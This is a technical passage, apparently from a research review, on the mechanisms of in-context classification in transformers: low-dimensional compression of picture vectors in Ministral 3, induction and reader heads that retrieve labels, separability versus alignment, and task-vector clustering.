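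Random vectors are also an easy case. In 1,024 dimensions they are nearly at right angles to one another, so all nine eigenvalues are close to 1 and the mismatch shrinks at similar speeds in all nine directions. Vectors for real pictures probably have much more in common. If every pair among nine pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.9, one eigenvalue would be 8.2 and the other eight would be 0.1. The theorem would then allow a step size of at most 0.03, and at the rate it gives, the mismatch would shrink by less than a fifth over 16 layers. With a step size of 0.3, the updates would overshoot in the direction of the large eigenvalue and never settle. That direction reflects what all the pictures share, so the differences between classes would lie in the eight slow directions. Repeating the simulation with picture vectors from Ministral 3 would show how much this matters.

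In separate runs, de Senneville and colleagues changed the features that most distinguish the construction from a real model.

| Change | Effect on convergence |
|---|---|
| Pictures attend only to earlier pictures | Slower, but the mismatch still falls steadily |
| Each short vector scaled to length one before every layer | Negligible |
| Softmax applied to the scores | Negligible, after two adjustments |

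Under the first change, the first picture can attend only to itself. Its original and short vectors both have length one, so its score is zero and its short vector never changes. Each later picture can still adjust its similarity to all the pictures before it. An exact match remains possible, but each short vector can settle only after the ones before it have settled.

The softmax run needed adjustments because softmax weights are positive and sum to one, while the construction needs scores that can be positive or negative and can all be zero. De Senneville and colleagues multiplied the head's output by nine, the number of vectors, and subtracted the mean from $X$ and $Z$ before the first layer. When the Gram matrices match, softmax gives every picture equal weight, so the head outputs the average short vector, which changes nothing if that average is zero. A trained model would need its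 own way of making these adjustments.

### Earlier constructions

The idea of a layer as a gradient step comes from work on linear regression. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) showed that one layer of linear attention can take one step towards fitting a weight vector $w$ to labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Starting from $w = 0$, a single step gives $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a query $x$ is

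$$\eta \sum_i y_i \left(x_i^\top x\right).$$

An attention head computes the same sum if it uses the dot product as its score and copies the labels. When the labels mark classes and every class has the same number of examples, the class with the highest prediction is also the one NCC gives. The compression uses the same kind of update but needs no labels, because the head copies the other pictures' short vectors instead.

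The regression result has more support from training. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* reports that models trained on simple regression tasks either behaved much like gradient descent or learned the same weights as the construction. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that one step of gradient descent is the best possible solution for a single layer of linear attention. De Senneville and colleagues set their weights by hand, so their proof shows that attention can compress in this way, but not that it would learn to do so in training.

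*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) also criticises the regression constructions as too far from real models, because they use linear attention and depend on a special token format that joins each input to its label. The compression depends on a special format too, because each token must hold the original and short vectors in separate coordinates. The objection to linear attention is weaker now that Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, have extended the approach to classification with softmax attention, although their result still concerns learning from labels. They showed that one softmax attention layer can take a gradient step in a transformed space, with a step size that depends on the prompt, and that trained one-layer models behave similarly.

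De Senneville and colleagues believe they are the first to show that linear transformers can project examples onto the principal components of the current prompt. He, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers*, had already built a transformer that finds the leading principal components of its input. It uses the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $XX^\top$ and rescales it, turning it towards the direction of greatest variance. Because this transformer uses a different kind of attention and outputs the directions instead of the compressed examples, De Senneville and colleagues' claim to be first still holds, but only in a narrow sense. He and Cao's transformer needs $2\tau + 4k + 1$ layers to find $k$ components with $\tau$ iterations, so ten components would take more than 41 layers, far more than the 15 in question.

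Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026), in *Attention-based PCA*, instead studied what attention learns during training. They analysed a simplified layer that learns to reconstruct each random vector in a prompt as a weighted average of all the prompt's vectors, including that one, and proved that the layer's learned weights align with the direction of greatest variance. When the variances differed between prompts but had one strong direction in common on average, the weights aligned with that direction, which suggests that training can favour directions that many prompts share. In their model, the weights hold the principal direction after training, whereas the compression of de Senneville and colleagues computes new directions for each prompt as it passes through the layers.

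### Why seventeen pictures might need only eleven dimensions

If the construction converged fully, the short vectors for a prompt with 17 pictures would span 17 dimensions, one per picture. The model's projection had an effective dimension of only about 11 for such prompts.

Slow convergence might explain this, although that is a conjecture. Suppose the Gram matrix of 17 pictures has ten eigenvalues of 1 and seven of 0.2, and the short vectors start with a quarter of each eigenvalue. The participation ratio at full convergence would be 12.6, which is below 17 because the eigenvalues are uneven. After 16 layers with a step size of 0.1, the large eigenvalues have reached 0.904 and the small ones 0.077. The participation ratio is then only 11.2 because the weak directions, though still present, contribute little to it.

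I chose those numbers to fit, and the explanation depends on two further assumptions.

The short vectors have to start small, because an eigenvalue that starts at 1 with a target of 0.1 is still at 0.28 after 16 layers, which would add to the effective dimension instead of lowering it. The weak directions also have to be much the same in every prompt, because the figure of 11 describes one projection fitted to thousands of tasks. If they varied between prompts, that projection would need to keep all of them.

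The content of the pictures may matter more than their number. Aircraft pictures alone gave a lower effective dimension than all the datasets together, with the same number of pictures per prompt. The construction would explain this only if aircraft pictures have more uneven eigenvalues. One could test the construction by computing the Gram matrix of the projected picture vectors at each layer. If the construction is right, the matrix's eigenvalues should approach those of the input pictures, starting with the largest.

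### The search for matching heads

De Senneville and colleagues then looked for heads in Ministral 3 whose output-value matrix resembles the one in the construction. For each head they calculated

$$s_{OV} = \mathrm{BDE}\left(\Phi_{\ell+1}^\top \Phi_{\ell+1},\; (\Phi_\ell W_{OV})^\top (\Phi_\ell W_{OV})\right),$$

where $\Phi_\ell$ is the vision projection at layer $\ell$ and BDE is the bilinear distortion error, the measure they also used to compare projections from different tasks. The score compares two ways of measuring how alike two vision vectors are. One applies the next layer's projection directly. The other passes the vectors through the head and then applies the current layer's projection. A low score means that the head's output preserves the similarities that separate classes, and the head in the construction scores exactly zero.

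The 2% of heads with the lowest scores, about 17 of 832, are labelled "dimensionality reduction heads". Most are before layer 15, where the effective dimension falls. Layers with many of them also attend more to other pictures in the prompt, although attention was not used to select the heads. In example tasks with flowers and cars, two of the heads attended mostly from a picture's sink tokens to the sink tokens of similar earlier pictures.

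In the main test, De Senneville and colleagues stopped vision tokens in these heads from attending to the vision tokens of other pictures, left all other attention intact, and trained new vision projections on the altered model. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen heads from before layer 15. Cutting this attention in the selected heads removed layer 15's advantage over the input in ten dimensions. This is the best evidence that the compression depends on comparing pictures, because the cut would not have affected a fixed projection that acted on each picture separately.

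The advantage was only about four percentage points to begin with. Accuracies in this study are averages over 1,000 tasks, so each has a sampling error of about one point. It would help to know whether the effective dimension of the new projections also stayed near its input value of 32, because the fall in effective dimension is the larger effect.

The selection also tests only part of the construction. Multiplying $W_{OV}$ by −1 leaves the score unchanged, so a head that subtracts other pictures' vectors scores as well as one that adds them. The score does not involve $W_{KQ}$, but the construction depends on the negative part of $W_{KQ}$, which makes two pictures attend to each other less once their short vectors are similar enough.

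Without that negative part, a head would only copy from similar pictures. This would be closer to the power method, since each layer would multiply an eigenvalue by $(1+\eta\lambda)^2$ and never stop at a target. In the example with 17 pictures, the participation ratio would fall from 12.6 to 10.2 in 16 layers, so copying could also lower the dimension. It would also produce the same attention to similar pictures. One could tell the two mechanisms apart by checking whether the query-key matrices of the selected heads are negative along the class directions and positive elsewhere.

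Another test is to compare pictures by their position in the prompt. The first picture can't attend to any other, so compression by comparison should be absent there and strongest in the last picture.

De Senneville and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find the exact circuit in a trained model, only a similar one that may be more sophisticated. They add that their theory doesn't explain how a model with softmax and one-way attention would approximate the exact circuit. The construction has one token per picture, whereas the model uses many, and averaging these vision tokens hides how they interact.

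### Examples that inform one another in Gemma 2

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) give independent evidence that examples in a prompt affect one another's representations. They studied the language model Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. To block information from flowing between two positions in the prompt, they replaced what one position received from the other with values from a prompt of random words.

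When the model could use only the paths within each example and from the examples to the final token, it kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitals and on capitalizing words. With ten examples, reopening the paths between examples brought accuracy to at least 90% of normal on all five tasks. Information moved between examples mainly in the lower half of the network, before the model combined the examples to produce an answer.

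Paths between examples mattered most when individual examples were ambiguous. Verbs such as "put" have the same present and past forms, so they fit both the past-tense task and simple copying. When seven of the ten examples used ambiguous verbs, the full model was right 95% of the time, but the model without paths between examples was right only 56% of the time. Without those paths, the model had still scored 93% on ordinary verbs.

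De Senneville and colleagues suggest that dimensionality reduction is one mechanism behind this exchange. The timing fits, but the information exchanged looks different from what the compression needs. On the capitals task, Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the inputs could read from one another with information from other prompts. Accuracy fell only when the replacements were no longer countries, so the paths carried the general type of input rather than the identity of particular examples. The compression needs similarities between specific pictures, because replacing one aircraft with another would change the head's score for that pair.

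The tasks may account for the difference. A model can apply a rule to name the capital of France without comparing France with the countries in the examples, but it has to compare pictures to classify them under nonsense labels. The same kind of replacement could be tried with pictures by letting the selected heads in Ministral 3 read from other pictures of the same dataset instead of those in the prompt. If the advantage in ten dimensions remained, the heads would need only general information about the kind of picture in the dataset. If it disappeared, as it did when de Senneville and colleagues cut the attention entirely, the compression would depend on comparing the particular pictures in the prompt.

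## From compressed representation to predicted label

After layer 16 of Ministral 3 (3B), about ten directions hold much of what distinguishes the pictures in a prompt, but they don't yet contain an answer. A label like "Rud" can't be inferred from a picture of an aircraft alone, so the model still has to find the earlier pictures most like the query, look up the labels that followed them and raise the score of the matching word.

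Induction heads look up the label. In their simplest form, they complete repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, a second "A" leads the model to predict "B". This depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the hidden state of the next, so the hidden state of B records that B followed A. When A appears again, the induction head uses this record to attend to B and copy it. Classification needs a looser match because the query is a new input. The head must attend to labels that followed inputs of the same class, so the hidden states it compares must be similar when their classes are the same.

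### Encoding, merging and retrieval

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues tested this account on Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, usually with four labelled sentences before the query. They divide the process into three steps.

1. Encoding. The forerunner token's hidden state comes to represent the sentence before it. Cho and colleagues checked whether sentences had the same nearest neighbours in these hidden states as in a separate model built to represent sentences. Agreement was highest at the forerunner tokens and rose with the number of examples. Without examples, the model encoded sentences it found surprising less well, but with eight examples this difference disappeared.

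2. Merging. Attention heads copy the encoded sentence from the forerunner token into the label token, which then holds both the sentence's class and the label. A centroid classifier fitted to forerunner tokens could still recognise the sentence's class in the label tokens, even when the label was wrong. The heads attended about equally to sentences with right and wrong labels, so they don't check whether the label fits.

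3. Retrieval. The query's forerunner token attends to label tokens that followed similar sentences and copies the labels. Cho and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if the label tokens received more than five times the attention they would get if the head attended equally to every token. More than half of these heads failed the same test when only the correct labels counted. Averaged over all heads, attention hardly favoured the correct labels, but the best heads favoured them strongly.

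To test whether the model depends on these steps, they blocked the attention each one needs in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was 68.6% with four examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Blocked path | Lowest quarter of layers | All layers | Random blocking, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's sentence to its forerunner token | −4.98 | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Query sentence to its forerunner token | −13.87 | −28.38 | −0.55 |
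| Each example's forerunner token to its label | −2.24 | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Labels to the query's forerunner token | −5.14 | −10.22 | −0.06 |

Each loss is larger than its random control, but the model may also use other routes. Removing the examples lowered performance by 17.9 points, whereas blocking the path from their labels to the query lowered it by 10.2. More than 40% of the examples' benefit therefore remained without direct label retrieval. Part of this remainder may come from attention between forerunner tokens, because each earlier one already holds a prediction of its own label that the query can copy. Blocking this route lowered performance by 1.6 points.

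The small loss from blocking the merging step is more surprising, since retrieval should fail if label tokens contain no information about their sentences. But label tokens can also get this information directly from the sentence's words, which the test did not prevent. More recent work suggests that models do this.

### A key and a value at each label

Gao and Gao traced the process in more detail in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with two classes of sentences and up to 12 examples. They describe each label token as a memory slot whose value is the label and whose key is the class of the sentence before it. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the key by attending from the label token to the words of the sentence. Later heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the query's class with the keys and copy the values that match.

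They separated keys from values with pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. They scored each answer by its margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats. At a margin of 0.7 nats, the right label is about twice as probable as the wrong one.

Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt changed the margin in Qwen3-4B by −7.18 nats. Transferring only the label tokens' attention values in layers 21 to 29 from the swapped prompt reproduced 86% of that change. Keeping the labels but replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class changed the margin by −2.87 nats, and transferring only the label tokens' attention keys in the same layers reproduced −2.35 nats of that change. Using a different sentence of the same class instead changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. The slot may store other details of the sentence, but they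 hardly affect the answer.

The query's class reaches the readers in a different direction from the keys. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 account for 40% of the effect of changing the query's class, and the direction they write has a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the key direction. The readers' query and key matrices match one direction to the other. A plain dot product between the hidden states of the query and the label tokens would miss most of this match.

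About ninety heads act as readers, and no single one is essential. Removing any one of them lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Gao and Gao attribute the large number of readers to the weak output of each head, since no head added more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer.

Other heads counteract the reader heads. Removing 24 heads that lower the score of the most recent label raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

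Reading the labels and producing the final scores are partly separate steps. On prompts with 12 examples, the margin was 0.68 nats. Attention heads in layers 30 to 35 directly contributed 0.66, those in layers 21 to 29 contributed only 0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11. But when Gao and Gao transferred the output of twenty readers from a prompt with the classes reversed, that output accounted for about 60% of the resulting change. The later heads and MLPs therefore process much of what the readers retrieve before it affects the scores.

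When the labels are ordinary words, their meanings also influence the prediction. Gao and Gao tested this with four pairs of classes, such as animals and food, using labels that describe the classes. In Qwen3-4B, the margin averaged 5.40 nats across the four pairs when each label was matched to the class it describes, and 0.35 when the labels were swapped. Half the sum of these margins, about 2.9 nats, comes from the examples, and half the difference, about 2.5, comes from the meanings of the words. De Senneville and colleagues used nonsense labels, which remove most of the effect of meaning, so their results describe retrieval more directly than results from an ordinary classification prompt would.

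### Induction heads after the peak layer

In Ministral 3 (3B), the number of induction heads per layer jumps just after layer 16, where class information in the text tokens is clearest. De Senneville and colleagues defined induction heads as the 5% of heads that attend most to the labels of the support examples while the model predicts the query's label. Because the cutoff is relative, some heads would qualify even in a model that never copied labels, so the useful evidence is which layers they occur in.

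To test whether heads attend to the right examples, each head was treated as a classifier. Its prediction was the class whose support examples received the most attention from the query's forerunner token. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The measurement was then repeated with the SDG removed after layer 16.

| Heads with accuracy above 80% | Intact model | SDG removed |
|---|---|---|
| All heads after the SDG forms | 14.77% | 1.42% |
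| Induction heads | 23.29% | 1.37% |

If the top row covers the 352 heads in eleven layers, its percentages correspond to a drop from 52 heads to 5. This drop is the most direct evidence that later heads use the compressed subspace to choose examples. For this test, however, de Senneville and colleagues report no control that removed random directions.

The fall also looks much more severe than the model's loss of accuracy, which was only 11 to 13 percentage points in the ablations described earlier. The cutoff may exaggerate the change, because a head that drops from 81% to 79% disappears from the count. Many weak heads can also be accurate together. Suppose each of 50 heads raises the correct one of two labels by 0.1 nats on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. One head would favour the correct label 58% of the time, but the sum of all 50 would favour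 it 92% of the time. Errors in real heads are probably correlated, so the gain would be smaller. Publishing the full distribution of head accuracy before and after removal would show how much the typical head lost.

De Senneville and colleagues suggest that low dimension makes it easier for many heads to use the same information. Each head compares tokens in 128 dimensions, so an accurate comparison that needs only ten leaves most of the head's capacity free, while one that needed all 128 would leave none. The number of accurate heads is consistent with this idea, but testing it would require varying the dimension of the subspace and counting how many heads learn to use it.

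The SDG also doesn't exactly match what these heads compute. It measures similarity between two forerunner tokens using the same projection for both, whereas an induction head compares the query's forerunner token with label tokens using a different matrix for each. If Ministral 3 works like the models that Gao and Gao studied, picture information must also reach the label tokens. One could test this by removing the 15 main SDG directions from the label tokens alone. A large loss would show that those tokens hold the keys, and would help explain why removing the same directions from the forerunner token alone had so little effect.

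The experiment with random labels also fits this sequence. Correct labels improved NCC accuracy only after layer 16, when label copying had become common. Once heads copy labels into the forerunner tokens, pictures of one class also share a predicted label, which makes them easier to group. Random labels differ within a class, so copying them doesn't help. NCC accuracy after layer 16 therefore reflects both picture information and predicted labels, so measurements of picture compression should stop at the peak layer.

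### Why one example per class may not be enough

Ministral 3 classified 34.4% of queries correctly with one example per class and 77.2% with two. Gao and Gao found a similar jump in their language models, from about 20% to between 60% and 80%, and traced it to a signal that controls the readers.

In Qwen3-4B, sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. Later heads collect this information into one direction at the query. If no label has repeated, the reader heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy little from the labels. Artificially adding the repeat signal moves their attention back towards matching labels. A label that appears only once can still be retrieved if other labels repeat, so the reader heads don't need two examples of the query's own class.

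The same thing may happen in Ministral 3. Doubling all 128 SDG directions raised its one-shot accuracy by 12.8 points, to 47.2%, so the model already had some class information that it wasn't fully using. A direct test would give one example of the query's class and two of each other class. If accuracy rose sharply, the missing repetition would be a better explanation than poor representations of the pictures.

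Gao and Gao also found that small transformers trained from scratch developed such a gate only when the answers to prompts without repeated labels were unpredictable. Under that condition, all four models that learned the task developed one. Their explanation is that copying a label after a single appearance is often a mistake in ordinary text.

### Separability and alignment

A hidden state can make classes easy to tell apart and still produce the wrong word. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes this with two properties, separability and alignment.

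For two classes A and B, the separability of the query states along a direction $u$ is the share that falls on the correct side of a flat boundary:

$$S(u)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i\in A}\mathbb{1}[u^\top h_i\ge 0]+\sum_{i\in B}\mathbb{1}[u^\top h_i<0]\right).$$

The maximum separability, $S^*$, is the highest value over all directions. At the output, every token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $E_v$, and its score is $E_v^\top h$. The model is right only if the correct label outscores every other token. Yang and colleagues prove that

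$$\text{accuracy}\le S^* .$$

When the model correctly predicts A, $(E_A-E_B)^\top h$ is positive, and when it correctly predicts B, this product is negative. Every correct answer therefore lies on the correct side of the boundary for the direction $E_A-E_B$, and no direction can have more states on the correct side than $S^*$ allows. Accuracy reaches this limit if $E_A-E_B$ points in the direction of greatest separability and no token other than A or B has the highest score. Yang and colleagues use "alignment" to mean these two conditions.

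Suppose the query states for A are (2, 0.1) and (3, −0.2), and those for B are (−2, 0.2) and (−3, −0.1). The first coordinate separates the two classes. If $E_A-E_B$ points along the second coordinate, only half the answers are right. Rotating the states by 90 degrees would bring accuracy to 100%, provided no other word scored higher, but would not make the classes any more separable.

The theorem is of little use when there are fewer query states than coordinates, because $S^*$ is then almost always 1 whatever the labels. Yang and colleagues report held-out classifier accuracy as separability, which avoids this problem but is not the quantity in the theorem.

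In Llama 2 70B, alignment increased only after separability had levelled off. Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 hardly changed separability but steadily improved alignment. Choosing examples similar to the query also raised accuracy, mainly by improving alignment.

To find which attention heads produce the two stages, researchers ranked the heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern and switched off the top 10%.

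| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Main effect on the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | |
| Random heads | 79.13% | Negligible |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% | Separability falls |
| Induction heads | 2.50% | Alignment falls, separability mostly remains |

An accuracy of 2.5% is far worse than guessing among the labels, so without induction heads the model must usually have produced some other word or systematically chosen wrong labels. Induction heads may therefore both make the label words more likely in general and select the right one. Scoring only the permitted labels would separate these effects.

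Yang and colleagues also kept only the ten directions in which the query states varied most, added back the average state, and applied the output step early. Accuracy improved by more than ten percentage points in some layers, especially soon after alignment began to rise. This suggests that irrelevant directions interfere with the readout. It isn't independent evidence that the subspace has ten dimensions, because they chose that number and the label directions were already becoming prominent in those layers.

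### How much information the readout loses

NCC at the peak layer classified about 90% of queries correctly, compared with 82.4% for Ministral 3. If both results come from the same queries, NCC was right and the model wrong on at least 7.6% of them. This suggests that information available at layer 16 doesn't always reach the output. The 3.9-point improvement from doubling the main SDG directions also supports this.

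Cho and colleagues found a larger gap in Llama 3 70B, which they propose to exploit by stopping the model early.

| Layers used | Model's own output step | Centroid classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 66.19% | 83.24% |
| Up to layer 34 | 49.29% | 84.27% |

The shortened model with a centroid classifier ran 2.38 times as fast as the full model with its ordinary output. The classifier was slightly more accurate at layer 34 than at the final layer, so the later layers hardly changed how much it could recover. They mainly improved the model's ability to express the answer as a word.

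Neither comparison gives a clean estimate of the loss. Cho and colleagues trained their classifier on 256 labelled inputs, whereas the model was given four examples in the prompt. In Ministral 3, NCC had an advantage because it used a projection already trained on the same datasets. A fairer test would use classes left out of that training and compare NCC's errors with the model's on identical prompts.

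The types of error the model makes would also help to locate the loss. Cho and colleagues describe a bias towards frequent labels, caused by induction heads that copy labels without regard to similarity. This bias can't explain much of the gap in Ministral 3, because each label appears three times in the standard prompt, but a bias towards recent labels could. When the last support example doesn't belong to the query's class, its label is one of two possible wrong answers. If the model gives that label in much more than half of its errors on those prompts, the heads are probably retrieving labels by position as well as by similarity.

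Some information may be lost even later. Yang and colleagues found that most layers after the start of alignment preserve label-related directions and suppress others, but the last few layers do the reverse. The accuracy of the early output also drops slightly in those last layers. Correcting the final label scores would not recover what they removed from the hidden state.

### Compression of the task

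Jiang and colleagues also describe an early stage of compression followed by a stage that produces the answer, but they measure how well the model distinguishes tasks. Each prompt contains 15 examples of a rule, such as replacing a letter with the next one or making it uppercase. For each task, they record the hidden state of the final separator, which comes just before the answer, in 100 prompts.

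Let $\bar h_t$ be the average state for task $t$ and $\mathrm{var}_t$ the average squared distance of that task's states from $\bar h_t$. The task-distance normalized variance is

$$\mathrm{TDNV}=\sum_t\sum_{t'\ne t}\frac{\mathrm{var}_t+\mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\lVert\bar h_t-\bar h_{t'}\rVert^2}.$$

If two prompts for "next letter" have states (1, 0) and (3, 0), and two for "to uppercase" have states (2, 4) and (2, 6), the averages are (2, 0) and (2, 5). Each variance is 1, and the squared distance between the averages is 25, so the fraction is (1 + 1)/(2 × 25) = 0.04. The sum counts the pair in both orders, so TDNV is 0.08. If every state moves halfway towards its task's average, the variances fall to 0.25 and TDNV falls to 0.02. TDNV grows with the number of tasks because it is a sum over pairs, so values from different collections of tasks are hard to compare.

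TDNV doesn't measure dimension. A variance of 1 along one direction and a variance of 0.1 along each of ten directions have the same total and so give the same TDNV, but the participation ratio within the task is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. A low TDNV also doesn't mean that classes are separable. If a positive review in a sentiment task were at (1, 0) and a negative one at (3, 0), moving both to (2, 0) would lower TDNV but erase the difference between the classes.

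TDNV fell and then rose with depth in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder. It followed the same U-shaped curve in Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention, so the curve can't be specific evidence for the attention-based compression that de Senneville and colleagues propose. In checkpoints of the 6.7-billion-parameter model Amber, TDNV was flat across layers before training and became more U-shaped as training progressed. Larger Pythia models had tighter task clusters in the middle layers and did better on the tasks, although this comparison covered only models with 14 to 410 million parameters.

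Two other measurements suggest what happens before and after the layer where TDNV is lowest. A task vector is a hidden state taken from a prompt with examples and inserted into a prompt without them. If the model then performs the task, the vector contains information about what to do. Task-vector accuracy rose as TDNV fell and peaked at the layer where TDNV was lowest. Early-exit accuracy, measured by applying the model's output step at an intermediate layer, stayed low until TDNV reached its minimum and then rose quickly.

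Jiang and colleagues interpret the later rise in TDNV as the model using the query to produce an answer. This doesn't easily explain the rise in the letter tasks, where the query is the same in every prompt. The correct answer is then also the same within each task, so differences in queries or correct answers can't spread the states apart. The rise could come from details of the examples, from wrong answers or from the averages of different tasks moving closer together. Plotting the variance within tasks and the distance between them separately would show which of the two changes.

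### Matching layers, different clusters

In these accounts, a model represents its input or task before it can express the answer as a word. The accounts differ in which hidden states they compare and what those states must distinguish.

| Account | Hidden states | What they distinguish | Sign that readout is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Senneville and colleagues | Forerunner tokens in one prompt | Picture classes | Induction heads become common |
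| Cho and colleagues | Forerunner and label tokens | Sentence classes | The query attends to labels |
| Gao and Gao | Label tokens and the query's last token | Sentence classes | Readers attend to matching labels |
| Yang and colleagues | Last tokens of different queries | Sentence classes | Alignment with label words rises |
| Jiang and colleagues | Last tokens from different tasks | Tasks | Early-exit accuracy rises |

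Yang and colleagues use early-exit accuracy as one of their measures of alignment, so their results can be compared with those of Jiang and colleagues by the layer where this accuracy starts to rise. Finding that layer in Ministral 3 would show whether the compression of class information also ends there. The three changes could occur at the same layer without having the same cause.

Studies disagree somewhat about what examples contribute before that point. Cho and colleagues found that examples improve the encoding of a sentence, while Yang and colleagues found that they barely improve separability. Both findings can be true, because a linear classifier may already do well without examples even if examples still improve each sentence's nearest neighbours. But the separability finding raises a question about the compression of pictures, which is supposed to depend on comparisons between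 examples. Measuring the same query picture alone and after nine others would show how much the other pictures change its class-separating directions.

The results on task vectors also seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues took the outputs of induction heads and added them at layer 30 of Llama 2 70B in prompts without examples. This greatly improved accuracy, and they argue that hidden states make good task vectors once those states align with the label words. But Jiang and colleagues found that task vectors become less effective just as the early output starts to work. The tasks may explain the difference. A vector that favours "positive" and "negative" helps with any film review, because one of those words is always the answer. In a letter task, a hidden state from a late layer may already favour the answer to its own query, which would be wrong for a different letter. Extracting task vectors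 from every layer of one model, for both kinds of task, would test this explanation.
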